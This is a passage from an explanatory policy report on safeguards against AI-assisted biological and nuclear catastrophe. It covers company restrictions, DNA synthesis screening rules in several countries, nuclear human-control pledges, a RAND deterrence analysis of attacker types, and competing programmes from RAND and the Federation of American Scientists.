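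Companies have since restricted some abilities further. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not offer protein design and certain other research biology capabilities for general use in its most capable model. Safeguards can also help detect misuse. According to Portside, after Anthropic found the five cases of worrying biological research on Claude, it banned the accounts and used what it had learned to protect newer models.

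It is unclear how much these measures achieve. The safeguards on mid-2025 models did little to hinder most of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study. Companies have since tightened safeguards, but there is no comparable public result for current models. Stricter filters also hinder scientists trying to cure diseases. Companies that set their own thresholds can change them, and might be tempted to if a competitor's model had fewer restrictions.

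Open-weight models are a more basic limit on prevention, because their developers publish the weights and anyone can download and run them on their own computer. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) notes that such models operate without company oversight and that no single intervention can close the resulting gaps. A developer cannot ban users or withdraw a published model, but it can test the model before release and, as the makers of Evo did, leave dangerous biological data out of the training.

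Safeguards on closed models can still be useful. If open-weight models were a year behind, the safeguards would give defenders about a year to prepare for each new capability. The value of that time would depend on how defenders used it.

Biological design tools need separate treatment because many come from universities that publish them freely. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, told Owens that open-source tools and data concerned her more than the proprietary ones companies already restrict. Like Bloomfield and his colleagues, she wants tiered access to the most sensitive data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, Google DeepMind's proof of concept for watermarking AI-generated proteins. The watermark would help DNA suppliers recognise where a design came from without stopping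 the protein from working. A watermark can identify only designs from tools that add one, so it could support other checks but not replace them.

### DNA synthesis screening

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Screening means that the supplier checks both the order and the customer.

For years screening in the United States was mostly voluntary. In 2024 the government told federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screened, and on 5 November 2026 it replaced that framework with a stricter policy. The new policy, described in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, use screening software that the National Institute of Standards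 and Technology (NIST) has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines that make DNA must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

An institution could lose its funding and remain ineligible for up to five years because of one researcher's violation. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

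*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article based on *Science* reporting, quotes several biosecurity experts on the new US rules for synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but notes that NIST has a lot to do quickly and may not get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thinks screening is necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

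The policy's main weakness is that it covers only buyers who take federal research money. Many suppliers may screen all customers anyway because one procedure is simpler, but suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would direct the Commerce Department to regulate DNA synthesis security. The House has a related bill. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine the two into a law covering all suppliers, which a later president could not change as easily as an executive policy.

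Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since 2024. The European Union is considering compulsory screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue, and may adopt it in 2027. A New Zealand bill has stalled because of a dispute over its provisions on genetic modification. China has no national screening policy, though some of its largest suppliers say they follow an industry standard.

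Worldwide screening coverage is probably poor. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. This count doesn't measure the share of orders screened, because other suppliers may screen without saying so and it counts all suppliers equally, whatever their size. Companies that skip screening can charge less, which puts those that screen at a disadvantage.

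A strong American law could help abroad too. American customers make 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and foreign suppliers would have to follow the law to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins think this could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The current policy will achieve less because it doesn't cover private buyers.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio also wants synthetic DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. The targets are sensible, but reaching 80% of suppliers would take a very large improvement if the present figure is close to 69 in 700.

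### Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

The most visible AI safeguard for nuclear weapons is a promise that people will decide whether to use them. The United States, Britain and France made this commitment in 2022. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over this decision, the first such joint statement by the United States and China.

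In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It called for human control and oversight of these systems. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against this one. The American vote suggests that turning the US pledge into an international rule will be difficult. It does not necessarily mean that the United States had abandoned the pledge, since a government can support a principle and still object to a particular text or forum.

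These pledges are also hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could change its software in a day without anyone outside noticing. The pledges are still useful, because making them requires little of governments and gives officers and officials grounds to object if someone later proposes an automatic launch system.

The pledges do not cover other routes to nuclear war, such as a leader's response to a false AI warning. For nuclear-adjacent systems and other high-risk military uses, the Federation of American Scientists recommends going beyond a person's formal approval, with independent review, records that investigators can check afterwards, and tests of how people behave when they use the system. These measures would do more to prevent a mistaken launch, though a government would probably have to rely on its own officials to carry them out.

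### Lone attackers and states

In August 2026, RAND published the study led by Guerra. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that the researchers considered only attacks about ten times as bad as COVID-19 or worse. They sorted possible attackers into six types, from individuals and small groups with few resources to states whose science is close to America's, and proposed nine overlapping defences.

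The attackers who are easiest to obstruct tend to be the hardest to deter. A lone attacker with little training may fail without access to information or materials. A state programme can usually get both, so other governments mostly have to persuade the state that an attack would not be worthwhile.

A simple model shows the difference. Let s be the chance that an attack achieves its aim, G the value of that aim to the attacker, a the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, and R the harm from retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile only if:

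s × G > a × R

States have much to lose, so R is large, and better methods of tracing an outbreak to its source would deter them by raising a. Good vaccines and hospitals would also help by lowering s. Owens notes that the RAND researchers count public health preparedness as a form of deterrence for this reason. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) builds its overall framework on the same idea, and treats attribution alongside prevention, detection and response.

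For an attacker who expects to die and does not care, R is close to zero, so threats are almost useless and the only option is to make the attack less likely to succeed. Preparedness might discourage even this person if the attack seemed bound to fail, but it would be unwise to depend on that.

The model does not apply to accidents, because they are not deliberate. The threat of retaliation and the screening of DNA orders would not prevent a leak from a state laboratory with its own supplies. Laboratory safety rules and early detection would be much more useful.

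The RAND team thinks that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies should share warning signs, because each may see only a piece that looks innocent by itself. Sharing would help most against small groups, but it would also give the authorities more information about scientists who have done nothing wrong. Some of the nine defences would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build, which is a long time given how fast the models are improving. Guerra told Owens that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed.

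### RAND's advice and the Federation's programme

In Scientific American, RAND's Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, improving pandemic surveillance, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, and investing in AI safety research. He does not want to stop AI development, because people value its likely benefits and the danger of extinction is very uncertain.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a larger, layered programme. Its foundation is a government with enough technical expertise to judge AI companies' claims for itself. The other layers are better testing of AI systems, security and access rules for the models, careful use of AI in high-risk institutions, support for defensive technology, and resilience for when prevention fails.

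Vermeer's advice is mostly about the weapons and society's ability to survive them, while most of the Federation's is about AI. His measures would help even if AI added very little to the danger, because fewer warheads would mean fewer deaths in any large nuclear war, however it started. But cutting warheads would not make a false alarm less likely, and the Federation's rules for using AI in military institutions might. The Federation is also right to warn that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks", because no amount of preparation would make a large nuclear war tolerable.

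Arms reductions can also make a country more vulnerable to a first strike. The attacker in the earlier example, with a 99% chance of destroying each target, would have about an 82% chance of destroying them all if there were 20 targets, up from 37% with 100. A country that cut its arsenal while AI was making weapons easier to find could therefore become more inclined to launch early. Governments could avoid much of this danger by first retiring the weapons that are easiest to destroy, such as missiles in known silos, and keeping those hardest to find.

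Pandemic surveillance has no such drawback for strategic stability, and nearly every set of proposals includes some form of it. It would be worth funding even if nobody ever used AI to make a pathogen, because natural outbreaks will keep happening.
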